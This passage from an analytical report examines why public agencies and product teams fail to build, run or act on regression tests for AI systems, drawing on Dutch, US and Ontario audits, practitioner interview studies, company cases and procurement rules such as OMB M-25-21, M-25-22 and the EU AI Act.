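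The ministry promised a full check of the software before anyone uses OxRec again, a protocol for evaluating the tools, and an investigation of the neighborhood and income questions. It expressed regret about the wrong categories but said that nobody could establish afterward whether they had led to different advice, because an officer's judgment cannot be reconstructed. That is a fair point about the advice, but anyone with the old answers could recalculate the scores.

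During the pause, officers continue to assess the risk of reoffending with a structured questionnaire, and a colleague may check the result. An internal note for the state secretary, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), confirms that OxRec is meant to return once the improvements are complete. The three tools for sexual offenses stayed in use because the ministry saw no need to pause them. Van Bruggen promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. Neither that update nor a restart appears to have been announced by early December.

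### Police profiles that expire after a year

Another Dutch audit from the same year describes a system with better routines but a different weakness. The police use this system, iTrechter, to search data from sensors, such as cameras that read license plates, for patterns that suggest a crime. Each pattern is called a profile, and a match is called a hit. The Algemene Rekenkamer, the national audit office, examined how a highway police team uses iTrechter in *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026).

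The auditors checked 48 risks and concluded that the police controlled most of them fully or partly. A public prosecutor has to approve every profile before use. Officers regularly discuss the profiles with their developers, who can then correct mistakes quickly. No profile may run for more than a year. A similar limit on OxRec would have required the probation services to reconsider it several times before the Inspectorate arrived.

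The highway team did not record what its hits led to, so it could not tell how many hits officers had followed up or how many of those had turned out to be justified. The team adjusted its profiles based on experience, but officers may well remember striking successes better than fruitless stops. Without recorded results, the team had no baseline against which to compare a revised profile. The Algemene Rekenkamer stressed that this was the practice of the team it studied, not of the police in general.

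This team seems never to have had a suite that could measure the accuracy of the profiles. The audit also found that iTrechter's software was out of date and could fail beyond repair. The police had been planning to replace it for five years. When they do, the team will have difficulty judging the new system because it has no recorded hit rates from the old one.

### Chat tools at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

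OxRec's errors stayed in its code, where an inspector could find them years later. A chat tool built on a language model can make a different mistake in every conversation, and the mistake leaves little trace unless someone records it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public health system, made such tools available to staff. In reports from January and June 2026, its inspector general criticized the department for having no proper way to track the tools' errors and for failing to classify the tools as high-impact.

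The classification determines which tests an agency has to do. Under White House rules from April 2025, federal agencies must test high-impact AI before they deploy it and monitor it afterward. The use of a tool outside that category can spread through an organization without testing or monitoring, and no required test will have been skipped.

An error log would also provide cases for a test suite. Suppose a doctor notices that a chat tool left a medicine out of a patient's summary and corrects it by hand. The patient is safe, but the tool may make the same error for the next doctor. If the first doctor can report the error, someone can turn it into a test case and run it on every later version.

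The inspector general found better governance in a pilot of note-taking software at the same department, which weakens the excuse that the department did not know how to supervise AI in health care. A pilot has a start date, a limited group of users and a decision at the end, all of which give people a reason to collect results. A general-purpose chat tool has no natural decision point, and its users can use it for tasks nobody had in mind when the department approved it.

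The chat tools again most closely match the case of a suite that was never built. The inspector general criticized a lack of oversight, which is not evidence that the department had built tests and later stopped running them.

### Identity checks and medical note-takers in Ontario

The 2026 audit by Ontario's auditor general covered two systems that had test results. For one, which checks people's identity, the evidence was a test by the vendor on 214 people. The province had no plan to test the system further or monitor it for bias.

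A test on 214 people can reveal a badly broken system, but it provides little information about rare errors or small groups. Even if the system had made no mistakes in the test, its true error rate could, with 95% confidence, be as high as 1.4%, or 14,000 errors in a million checks. If 20 of the 214 people belonged to a particular ethnic group, the error rate for that group could be as high as 14%. Finding out whether a system fails some groups more often than others requires either a much larger test or records from real use. Ontario had not planned for either.

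The vendor's result may have been accurate on the day of the test, but the province had no suite of its own to run after an update. The identity checks are therefore another case in which a suite was never built. A retest by the vendor on a new version would help only if it used comparable people and reported the results in the same way.

The other system was software that drafts a doctor's notes from the audio of a medical appointment. Ontario tested competing vendors' products on two simulated recordings and approved 20 vendors. The auditors found errors among those 20 vendors' products. Accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's total score and had no minimum, so a product could have scored zero for accuracy and still received 96 out of 100.

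Two recordings are also too few. A product that made a serious mistake in one appointment out of ten would have an 81% chance of making none in two recordings, and a 12% chance of making none in 20. However, more recordings would have made little difference under Ontario's scoring rules, because even a product that failed all of them could have won approval on its other merits.

In this case somebody ran a test and saw mistakes, but no release gate made those mistakes grounds for refusal. A set of cases without a pass mark is not yet an evaluation suite, so this is also an example of a suite that was never built. If the province kept the two recordings and each vendor's notes, it would still have a small baseline for checking whether later versions were better or worse.

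### Cuts to public testing staff

None of these audits documents an organization that built a suite for repeated use and then cut it. Among government staff cuts, the clearest candidate for such a case is at the Pentagon. In May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing of weapons and other military systems, including those that use AI. The order reduced the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

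The order proves that the capacity to test was cut, but not that any particular AI system lost its tests. The armed services carry out most of the testing, while the office reviews their plans and reports independently on the results. With half the staff, the office might review fewer systems, review each one less thoroughly, or drop work that really was redundant. An auditor would need two records to place an AI system under "plan cut before completion": its test plan from before May 2025, and evidence that the testers later did less than the plan required. Military test plans are often secret, so outsiders might be unable to confirm such a case even if one exists.

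The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, is a weaker candidate. It lost about a quarter of its workforce in 2025, which could easily disrupt its work on AI. Staff might stop rerunning the tests on a system still in use, which would be an abandoned evaluation. But the agency might instead delay a new system or switch an old one off, leaving less to test. Head counts don't show which of these happened, but the dates of each system's last change and last test could.

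## Why do product teams stop running or using their evaluations?

Audits can show that tests are missing but seldom explain why. In interviews, the reason people who build AI products give most often is that their team has results but can't tell what to change. Teams also lack expert time, distrust scores that vary, disagree about what a good answer is, or don't make anyone responsible for testing. Most of this evidence explains why teams never build a suite or ignore the one they have. Far fewer accounts describe a team that built a suite and then stopped running it.

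### Results that lead to no decision

For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Willem van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. They presented the study at CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference. The interviewees worked on products such as a speech system for health care, a tool for analyzing legal documents and a question-answering service for local government. Their employers ranged in size from fewer than five people to more than 500. Most built on a vendor's model, as the invented benefits office does.

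Van der Maden and colleagues sorted the interviewees' work into ten practices. Four are ways of judging outputs: informal trials, or "vibe checks" (12 people), user feedback (17), expert review (15) and automated tests (13). Three are parts of test design: deciding what to assess (14), choosing measures (14) and turning improvised checks into reusable ones (11). The other three are organizational. Thirteen people described getting colleagues to agree on what they were measuring, ten described arguing for time and money, and only six described documenting their methods. A suite is hard to maintain if nobody has written down why the team chose its cases and pass marks.

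The study also describes five challenges, four of which earlier research had documented: agreeing on the purpose of an evaluation (10 of the 19 interviewees), defining what counts as good (13), choosing a method (13), and technical or staffing obstacles (10). The fifth, which gives the paper its title, is turning results into improvements, and 17 interviewees described it.

Sometimes an evaluation's result is too vague to act on. One team had a young Black woman test its chatbot, and she found it patronizing. The team hadn't noticed this and took the complaint seriously, but couldn't tell from it whether to change the prompt, the chatbot's persona or the length of its answers.

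A precise result can be just as hard to use if it doesn't show what caused the errors. If the benefits assistant gets only 30 of its 40 payment questions right, the cause may be the document search, the prompt, the model or some combination. One interviewee described a failure that might come from six components acting together, so the team had to develop a separate set of tests to find the cause.

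A researcher at a company that makes case management software described a team that had chosen a measure but had no plan for using it. The team had decided to measure groundedness, which is how far the assistant's answers are based on the documents that customers supply, partly because her colleagues rejected it least. When she asked what they should do if the score came out at 0.5, the developers avoided the question, and the most she got was a promise to "monitor for trends". Nobody answered when she asked whether the company would withdraw the product over bad scores.

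This team didn't know what would raise its score, which is a technical problem, but it had also never decided what score was too low. A release gate would have solved the second problem, since a team can hold back a version that scores 0.5 before anyone knows why it scores that low. The researcher did not say that the team had stopped measuring, so this is not an abandoned evaluation. But a team that ignores its results has little reason to keep running its evaluations.

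Another interviewee, a data scientist at a large company, described a general pattern in which evaluators find faults late in development but have no solution, so everyone decides to release the product and deal with the faults later. The company is then stuck with known faults that nobody will pay to fix.

Zhang and Esposito (2026) model this problem economically in *Reliability of AI Agents*. In their model, the value of an evaluation is how much a firm reduces its expected losses by choosing repairs after seeing the results instead of before. If the firm would make the same repairs whatever the results were, the evaluation is worth nothing, and the firm would save money by stopping it. However, going back to the previous version of a system is also a kind of repair, and a firm can do it without finding out what caused the failure.

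The gap therefore affects regression tests less than single scores. If an answer was right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, and the only change was an edit to the prompt, the team can undo the edit. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend making one change at a time and measuring after each. This method fails after a silent update by the vendor, because the team has made no change to undo.

### Few people tried systematic testing and found it useless

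An older study, *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), offers a rough check on whether teams gave up because testing disappointed them. The researchers interviewed 26 people at Microsoft, then emailed a survey to 12,878 more. They received 332 responses, and 182 of those respondents went on to the questions about language models. For many of the techniques listed, respondents could say that they had tried the technique and would recommend it, had found it somewhat useful, or had not found it useful.

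| Technique | Had tried it | Had tried it and not found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as grader | 50.6% | 3.3% |
| Team standards for evaluation | 48.7% | 0.7% |
| Graders that accept a range of answers | 43.3% | 0.7% |
| Automated tests of the whole product | 38.2% | 0.6% |
| Clear scoring rules | 33.8% | 0.7% |
| Automated test runs on a schedule | 29.6% | 0.7% |

At most 182 people answered, so 0.7% is a single person. Model graders had the most critics, but only about one in 15 of the people who had tried them found them useless. The answers don't show whether people still used a technique, and people who had lost interest in testing may not have filled in the survey. Still, if teams at Microsoft were dropping their tests, disappointment with the techniques was probably not the main reason.

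Microsoft also made it difficult to skip the tests. One interviewee said that every change of model required a rerun of the prepared tests, red teaming, and approval from an internal safety board. Such a rule keeps a suite in use, but it also adds work to each model change. In the survey, 40.4% of respondents reported trouble with evaluation after moving to a new model.

In later interviews at organizations much smaller than Microsoft, Van der Maden and colleagues found the same reliance on manual testing and the same difficulty defining a good answer. However, they misreport one figure from the Microsoft study, saying that only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms. In the original, 36.3% of respondents agreed that many teams lacked such mechanisms or evaluated inconsistently.

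### The cost of expert labels

An evaluation suite needs someone who can judge which answers are right. If a language model will do the grading, hamel.dev recommends collecting 100 to 200 expert verdicts for each type of failure, partly to check that the model agrees with the expert. If the benefits office wanted a model to grade three qualities, such as plain language, an experienced caseworker would need 10 to 20 hours to provide the verdicts, at two minutes each.

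The office can probably manage that once. But it will need the same caseworker again when the rules change or a new model makes new kinds of mistakes, and there may be nobody else to ask. In most enterprise teams, only a few people have the necessary expertise, according to *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026). If the caseworker changes jobs, the labels can easily go out of date.

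The evidence mostly concerns teams that struggled to get started. Several of van der Maden's interviewees found specialists expensive to recruit, and one said colleagues considered test work boring. These accounts, like the months of labeling that Pan and colleagues heard about, explain why a team might never build a suite, or might cut its plan short. The cost of new labels could plausibly lead teams to drop a finished suite, but none of these interviewees described that happening.

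The cost of running the tests is more relevant to why teams stop. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people at 12 organizations who build agents for software engineering, and a survey of 80 other practitioners. One interviewee said that a full regression test for every code change would be prohibitively expensive. Some teams save money by running a representative subset of the cases or using smaller models, and about three-quarters of the survey respondents rated such measures as effective. A team that does this may go a long time without running its full suite.

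### Scores that change from run to run

Language models vary their answers, so the same version of a system can pass a test and fail it an hour later. One of the 20 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed had seen this happen, could not tell whether chance or a design flaw was to blame, and concluded that "the regression test itself is broken." Eighteen of the 20 said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether their agent's output was good, though in some cases the problem was outdated or expensive tests.

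Graders vary too. In the Microsoft survey, 65.6% of respondents reported that model graders were unreliable and often needed several attempts. According to *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks*, a standard deviation of 0.15 between repeated grades is enough to flip some borderline verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1 with a pass mark of 0.5.

Habits from ordinary software development make the problem worse. A Microsoft interviewee complained to Nahar and colleagues that engineers expect every test to pass, whereas 63 failures on a benchmark may only reflect the system's limits. In a regression test, those failures are no cause for alarm if the same 63 cases failed before.

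Frequent false alarms could lead a team to distrust its suite, ignore it, and eventually switch it off. The interviews contain evidence of the distrust, but not of teams switching suites off as a result. Unlike the cost of labels, however, false alarms arise only once a team has tests to run, so they are a more plausible reason for teams to stop.

### Disagreement about what counts as good

A legal researcher among van der Maden's interviewees described four groups with different concerns. The employer worried most about invented facts, the vendor and the users might each care about something else, and the technical staff looked at the system's settings. One interviewee's team at Microsoft had argued repeatedly about what counted as a bug. Standards also fail to transfer between products. Someone who worked on filtering media content pointed out that a list of banned words doesn't work for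 a music catalog, because lyrics contain all of them.

Without agreement, nobody can write a grader or set a pass mark, so disagreement mainly explains why suites never get built. It can also lead teams to measure less than they planned. The researcher who asked about groundedness said her colleagues had given up on measuring relevance because it was too hard. Teams may also drop a compromise measure when time is short, since few people will defend it.

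Even one person's idea of a good answer can change as they read more answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this *criteria drift*. In the study, nine people who could program used a tool that turned their verdicts on a model's answers into automatic graders. The model had to pick out names from tweets. Two participants began by failing any answer that included a word other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to pass any made up *mostly* of proper nouns. Five of the nine reinterpreted their criteria like this and wanted to add new ones for mistakes they had not foreseen. One participant twice marked an answer as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

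A suite can become outdated when the expert's standard drifts. The first labels no longer match that standard, and a new model can cause further drift by making different mistakes. One participant asked how to maintain the tests over time, and whether it would mean repeating the entire process. If it does, maintenance takes almost as much work as building the suite, and a busy team will be tempted to put it off.

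Later studies support part of this account. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that criteria drifted among both experts and lay users, but questioned how much of this was a real change in standards rather than a reaction to the particular outputs on screen. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant scoring medical cases by blood loss added the patient's age as a criterion after noticing that bleeding is more serious in children. Participants in that study made few such additions, rarely deleted anything, and then used the list as a stable reference for further work. hamel.dev also warns against underestimating drift, but its coauthor Shreya Shankar was the first author of the 2024 study, so this is not independent confirmation. People clearly revise their criteria early on, but it is unknown whether the criteria keep changing for months or whether any team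 has dropped a suite for that reason.

### Tests that are nobody's job

*AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 AI companies with ties to a startup accelerator. At 19 of them, developers test the product as a side task. Five have dedicated testers, and three rely entirely on users' feedback after launch. Seventeen companies reported low confidence that a new version was better than the last, and two reported none.

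When testing is a side task, a developer who is behind schedule can skip it without asking anyone, and no budget or job disappears to show that it has stopped. Most of the surveyed companies had nobody whose main job was to notice when testing stopped, though the survey doesn't show how often it stops this way.

An engineer at Microsoft gave Nahar and colleagues a rare example of an evaluation that stopped for a while. Her team depended on another team's evaluation infrastructure, which nobody on her own team fully understood. Sometimes they would look at the dashboard and find no data for the past two weeks, and someone would have to track down a person on the other team to ask why. Nobody seems to have decided to stop measuring. OxRec's missing checks likewise had no owner.

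A team that has already promised a release date can do little about bad results that arrive late, as in the data scientist's account of launches with known faults. Another of van der Maden's interviewees said that evaluation at her company had not been systematic and so had not influenced the design at all. For some products, late results are unavoidable. Pan and colleagues describe AI agents for insurance whose mistakes are discovered only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

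Late results help explain why teams ignore their evaluations. They may also lead teams to stop running the tests, because people who have seen several releases go ahead despite failures will reasonably conclude that the tests don't matter.

### Tools that take too long to learn

One of van der Maden's interviewees found that the effort of learning a new evaluation platform often outweighed the benefit. Teams then make do with spreadsheets, which the researchers say become unmaintainable as the work grows. This would explain how a working suite becomes outdated, although the study doesn't follow any team through the process.

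Husain and Shankar (2026) complain in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* that evaluation tools "often get in the way" by steering teams toward generic metrics before they have looked at their own data. Husain and Shankar teach a course on evaluation and were publishing their own alternative, so they stand to benefit if readers agree.

Many developers never choose an evaluation tool at all. Sokolov, Gasparian and colleagues interviewed eight engineers for JetBrains, a company that makes programming software, and found that people without a machine learning background often try a product by hand, release it, and then rely on user feedback (*In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features*, 2026).

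JetBrains also published usage data for its own tool, which records what an agent does while it runs. The tool gained 970 users in four weeks. About 40% of people who installed it from a prompt shown when they ran their code recorded at least one run, compared with about 12% of those who came through an announcement of new features. In the fourth week, 26% of everyone who had installed the tool was still active. Sokolov and colleagues attribute the low uptake mainly to the tool supporting only one agent framework. This first version could not yet run evaluations, so its figures are weak evidence about evaluation suites, but they suggest that many people install a tool and never use it.

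### What named companies report

Companies have little reason to publicize a suite they dropped, and most interview studies keep employers anonymous. The firm with the most detailed public record is micro1, which uses an AI agent called Zara to conduct job interviews. Between March and August 2026, its reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks. The firm changed the live version only three times in that period, and Zhang and Esposito found no change-log entry that cited an evaluation finding.

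The log can't show that the engineers ignored the scores. They may have acted on findings without mentioning them, or saved up many repairs for a few large releases. Serious failures increased for about six weeks after the April release and then fell, which Zhang and Esposito interpret as the delay between a finding and its repair. The reviewers kept scoring throughout, so micro1 is an example of a suite that kept running but whose results had no visible link to decisions.

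The same case shows how a firm could wrongly decide that its evaluations were achieving nothing. Zara improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the five months, but the raw scores stopped rising when a stricter reviewer joined. The two main reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the improvement.

Descript, which makes audio and video editing software, presented a successful evaluation suite at a 2026 Anthropic developer conference. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a suite based on real user projects that produces results on quality, cost and speed less than six hours after a change of model, soon enough to affect the decision to switch. Anthropic sells models and encourages customers to evaluate them, so its conference was an unlikely place to hear about a suite that failed.

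Van der Maden and colleagues warn of a similar bias in their sample. They recruited through professional networks, which may have favored people already thinking about evaluation. They may also have missed teams that had abandoned formal evaluation entirely and would be best able to explain why that happens.

### Are informal checks a failure?

Van der Maden and colleagues regard vibe checks as a necessary adaptation. They argue that a general-purpose model behaves differently in each product, that many questions have no single right answer, and that teams can no longer tell from familiar metrics what to fix. They conclude that researchers should help teams make their informal judgments more systematic rather than try to replace them. They cite studies from before and after the rise of large language models, all of which found that teams relied heavily on manual testing. But teams would also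 keep testing by hand if they lacked the time or money for anything else.

Others put systematic tests at the center of development. Anthropic warns that teams without them get stuck in "reactive loops", finding faults only after launch and causing new ones with each repair. hamel.dev reports that evaluation and error analysis took 60% to 80% of development time. Practice may be moving in this direction. Lyu and colleagues found in 2026 that teams increasingly define their tests early and use them to guide development, and at one organization data scientists ran evaluations after every deployment. However, 15 of their 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies. Code is also easier to check than most kinds of output, such as the answers of a benefits office's chatbot, because a computer can run code.

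The two sides are closer in practice than they sound. For a team that is just starting, hamel.dev recommends that one expert spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change, which is close to a vibe check. Subjective verdicts can also serve as a baseline if someone records them. One of van der Maden's interviewees, the designer of a creative writing assistant, ran similar prompts for different characters and scored the answers out of ten in a huge spreadsheet. She still called the result "vibes", but she could repeat the exercise after a model swap and compare the scores.

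## What do contracts and rules allow or require after purchase?

Most organizations rent or buy their AI from a vendor, so a team that wants to rerun its tests may lack the rights to do it properly. The contract determines whether the team can try a new version before it goes live, hear about a change in advance, or refuse it. US federal agencies must now secure the right to test repeatedly, but they can decide whether to demand notice of changes or the power to block them. The EU's stricter duties do not apply yet. None of these rules requires a buyer to rerun its tests every time the vendor updates a model.

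### Thirteen purchases by US agencies

The best evidence about such contracts comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. Auditors analyzed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials in charge. GAO chose the 13 purchases for their variety, so they can't be used to estimate how common any problem is.

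The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help write local plans for reducing the damage from natural disasters. Awarding a new contract would have taken too long, so FEMA used an existing one, which limited the AI terms it could add. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that, as a result, they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award to improve its planning features. FEMA staff could presumably still have tried the tool on their own questions. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026. GAO gives no reason, so it is unknown whether the lack of testing played a part.

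A second FEMA tool searched aerial images for damaged buildings. Officials noticed that its model had trouble telling types of dwellings apart, and they expected more mistakes in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of these reports. Each observation could have become a test case for the next version. FEMA extended its use of the vendor by 12 months but had retired this tool too by February 2026.

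In Maven, a Defense Department program, AI picks out potential targets in geospatial imagery for people to assess. The department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They are now adding metrics and performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. Better testing alone would not have solved the problem, because even if a test had shown that an updated model missed more vehicles than the old one, the vendor would not have broken any contract term.

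The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) retired SoKat in January 2023, before it went into production. The tool searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts so that it could alert crisis responders. VA concluded that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Ending the tests was legitimate because the department also ended the system. But officials did not document what they had learned, even though VA had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. Without a record, the teams working on those purchases cannot easily use SoKat's results as a baseline or turn its mistakes into test cases.

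GSA's own USAi platform is the main counterexample. It gives federal agencies access to chatbots from several companies, and its officials run the leading models through the same tests over time to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. The results bear directly on a decision, unlike many evaluations that product teams described in interviews. However, GAO relied on the officials' account and did not report the scores or how often they run the tests. The tests also cover models rather than finished products, so agencies still need their own suites.

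Vendors sometimes include AI in products that agencies want for other reasons. When GSA was acquiring software to track building maintenance, the vendor offered a chatbot with it that GSA had not required. GAO warns that if a contract has no AI terms, the agency faces a greater risk of unexpected costs and of a model that becomes less reliable over time.

GAO recommended that each of the four agencies systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases, and all four agreed. Those lessons would help future buyers write better contract terms, but GAO did not recommend a testing schedule.

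### Contract terms for repeat testing

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) sets out the contract terms that agencies should seek. This memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), usually called M-25-22, applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids from September 30, 2025, and to extensions of older contracts after that date. All the agreements GAO examined predate the memo, so their gaps are not evidence that it has failed.

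Repeat testing depends on five contract terms, and M-25-22's provisions are much firmer on some than on others. The middle column shows what each term would do for the invented benefits office with its 200 test cases.

| Term | Use to the benefits office | Position in M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a test version | Staff can run the 200 cases before claimants use the new model | Vendors must give agencies the access and time for independent evaluation, but there is no specific right to try an unreleased version |
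| Notice of model changes | Staff know when to run the cases | Agencies "should consider" requiring notice of new features and components |
| Test data the vendor cannot see | The vendor cannot adjust the model to the 200 questions | Agencies must use data they have defined for independent evaluations, but keeping it from the vendor is only a "should" |
| Right to refuse or delay a change | The office keeps the old model until the new one gets payments right | OMB encourages agencies to set standards that a new version must meet, or to require a return to the old one |
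| Money for reruns | The office can pay for model use and a caseworker's time | No provision |

Contracts must also let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year. A fixed schedule is a poor substitute for notice of changes, because a fault introduced by a model change the day after a quarterly test could affect users for almost three months before the next one. Even a notice clause might miss some changes, because a vendor could argue that an updated version of the same model is not a new feature or component.

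When the model runs on the vendor's computers, the buyer has to send every test question there, which makes it difficult to keep test data from the vendor. The buyer therefore needs a promise that the vendor will not store the questions or train on them. OMB requires a ban on using nonpublic agency data to train commercially available AI without the agency's consent, but a vendor's engineers might still read the questions in a log. The buyer could keep some cases in reserve and use them only for important decisions.

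Agencies may let the vendor do the testing, but they must monitor the testing closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. A contract term requiring this would have better protected Ontario when it relied on a vendor's test of its identity checks.

The staff time for reruns is easy to leave out of a contract because nobody has to spend it before launch. If a caseworker takes two minutes to grade each of the benefits office's 200 answers, one run takes nearly seven hours and quarterly runs take about 27 hours a year. The office can manage this if it has planned for those hours; otherwise, the caseworker has to fit every rerun around their ordinary work.

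Some contracts prohibit testing outright. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that nearly licensed a generative AI platform under a contract prohibiting any "test or review" of the system, although the school had experts in AI governance and a standing AI committee. The vendor dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations, which suggests that the clause may have been standard text that few customers challenge.

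M-25-22 applies only to federal agencies, so it would not have protected the law school and would not protect the benefits office. It also excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors, and AI that is part of a national security system, which probably includes Maven.

GSA has since issued its own clause for AI purchases. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported on October 1 that the agency had acted before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some commenters on the draft were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). By early December, few if any contracts could have run long enough under the clause to show whether it leads to more testing.

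### Duties of US agencies before and after launch

A companion memo, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers AI that agencies use, whether they bought it or built it. Its testing requirements apply only to high-impact AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on matters such as people's rights, health, safety, or access to housing, jobs and public programs. A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

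Before launch, the agency must test a high-impact system in a way that reflects expected real-world results. It must also write an impact assessment, have it reviewed by a colleague who did not help develop the system, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk. An agency that can't examine the vendor's model must test it by sending it questions and checking the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting back the results.

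After launch, the agency must monitor the system through testing and periodic human review "where feasible". It must design the monitoring to detect changes in the system, the data and the circumstances of use. The impact assessment must include a schedule for reassessments and explain what the agency will do after a significant modification. If a high-impact system does not comply with these rules, the agency must safely discontinue its use.

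OMB defines a significant modification as a change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. A model swap could easily do that, but an agency often cannot tell whether its old results are misleading until it reruns the tests. It would be simpler to treat every model swap as significant until a rerun shows otherwise. Agencies may adopt that rule, but M-25-21 does not require it.

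An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system if the officer concludes in writing that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision and must reconfirm the waiver every year. The officer must publish a summary and tell OMB within 30 days, but does not need OMB's approval. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the officer certifies them.

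Concluding that a system is not high-impact is a much easier way to avoid the duties. Some uses, including medical diagnosis and decisions about continuing benefits, are presumed to be high-impact, but an official can decide otherwise by sending written documentation to the Chief AI Officer. A chatbot that only answers questions about benefits might not be a principal basis for any decision, even if a wrong answer persuades someone not to apply.

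### What agencies reported in 2026

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put these practices in place. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the government technology site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. VA filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact systems and moved four others out of deployment. NASA said its single high-impact system had proper safeguards, but the agency's inventory showed that monitoring rules were still in progress and that nobody had completed the independent review.

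Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which removed the duty to test and monitor them. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These decisions may have been correct, since office software is often not the basis for decisions about people. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop's questions.

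Waivers were rare. In one of the few, the Department of Energy waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department also listed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it didn't need a waiver.

*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, found large gaps in federal agencies' 2025 AI inventories. Of the more than 3,600 uses listed, 445 were high-impact, and more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about risks. Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses with the previous year's list. Of those that had counted as affecting rights or safety under the Biden administration's rules, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis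 for a decision.

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of the same data, breaks down the 445 high-impact systems by safeguard. Agencies reported established monitoring for 40 and monitoring in progress for 87. They did not say whether they monitored the remaining 318. A blank entry does not prove that a system is unmonitored, and some of these systems were not yet in use. The tally uses the combined 2025 inventory, so it may omit later updates such as VA's.

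Disputes over which AI uses count as high-impact continued after the deadline. Under M-25-21, AI for screening job applicants is presumed to be high-impact. In August, the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably is not, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An opinion article, Washington Technology's *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026), criticizes agencies for labeling only one of more than 50 AI uses in procurement and administration as high-impact. The others include a VA tool that drafts and analyzes procurement documents, and VA had no process for monitoring the tool.

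These sources show whether agencies reported having a safeguard, but not when each system was last tested or when its model last changed, so they can't show how many agencies reran their tests after an update.

### Would a vendor's update trigger the EU's rules?

The EU's AI Act places most of its testing duties on the provider of a high-risk system. The provider is the organization that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. If a European benefits office builds a system on a rented language model to assess whether people qualify for support, the office is the provider, even though another company made the model. That use is on the Act's high-risk list. An assistant that only answers general questions would probably not be high-risk.

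The provider must have a plan for monitoring the system after launch, and must collect and analyze data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Any other organization that uses the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions, report risks, and suspend use if necessary. These duties apply whether or not the system has changed.

Before launch, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness. For most uses on the list, the provider does this itself. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and affects the system's compliance, or if it gives the system a new purpose.

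How this applies to a vendor's update depends on the circumstances:

- If the vendor makes the model faster and its answers stay equally good, the office probably does not need a new assessment.
- If the vendor replaces the model, the original assessment did not plan for this, and accuracy falls below the level the office had declared, the change is very likely substantial.
- If the original assessment described how the office would test and approve replacement models, a replacement that passes is probably not substantial.
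- If the vendor changes the model silently, the change may be substantial without anyone at the office knowing that it has happened.

The Act's preamble mentions a new operating system or software architecture as a change that may affect compliance. Replacing the language model is at least as likely to change the answers. The office would need a regression test to measure that change, so a sensible provider would rerun its suite, but the Act does not explicitly require this for each update. The Act does require a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The office could use that agreement to secure notice of changes and access to a test version.

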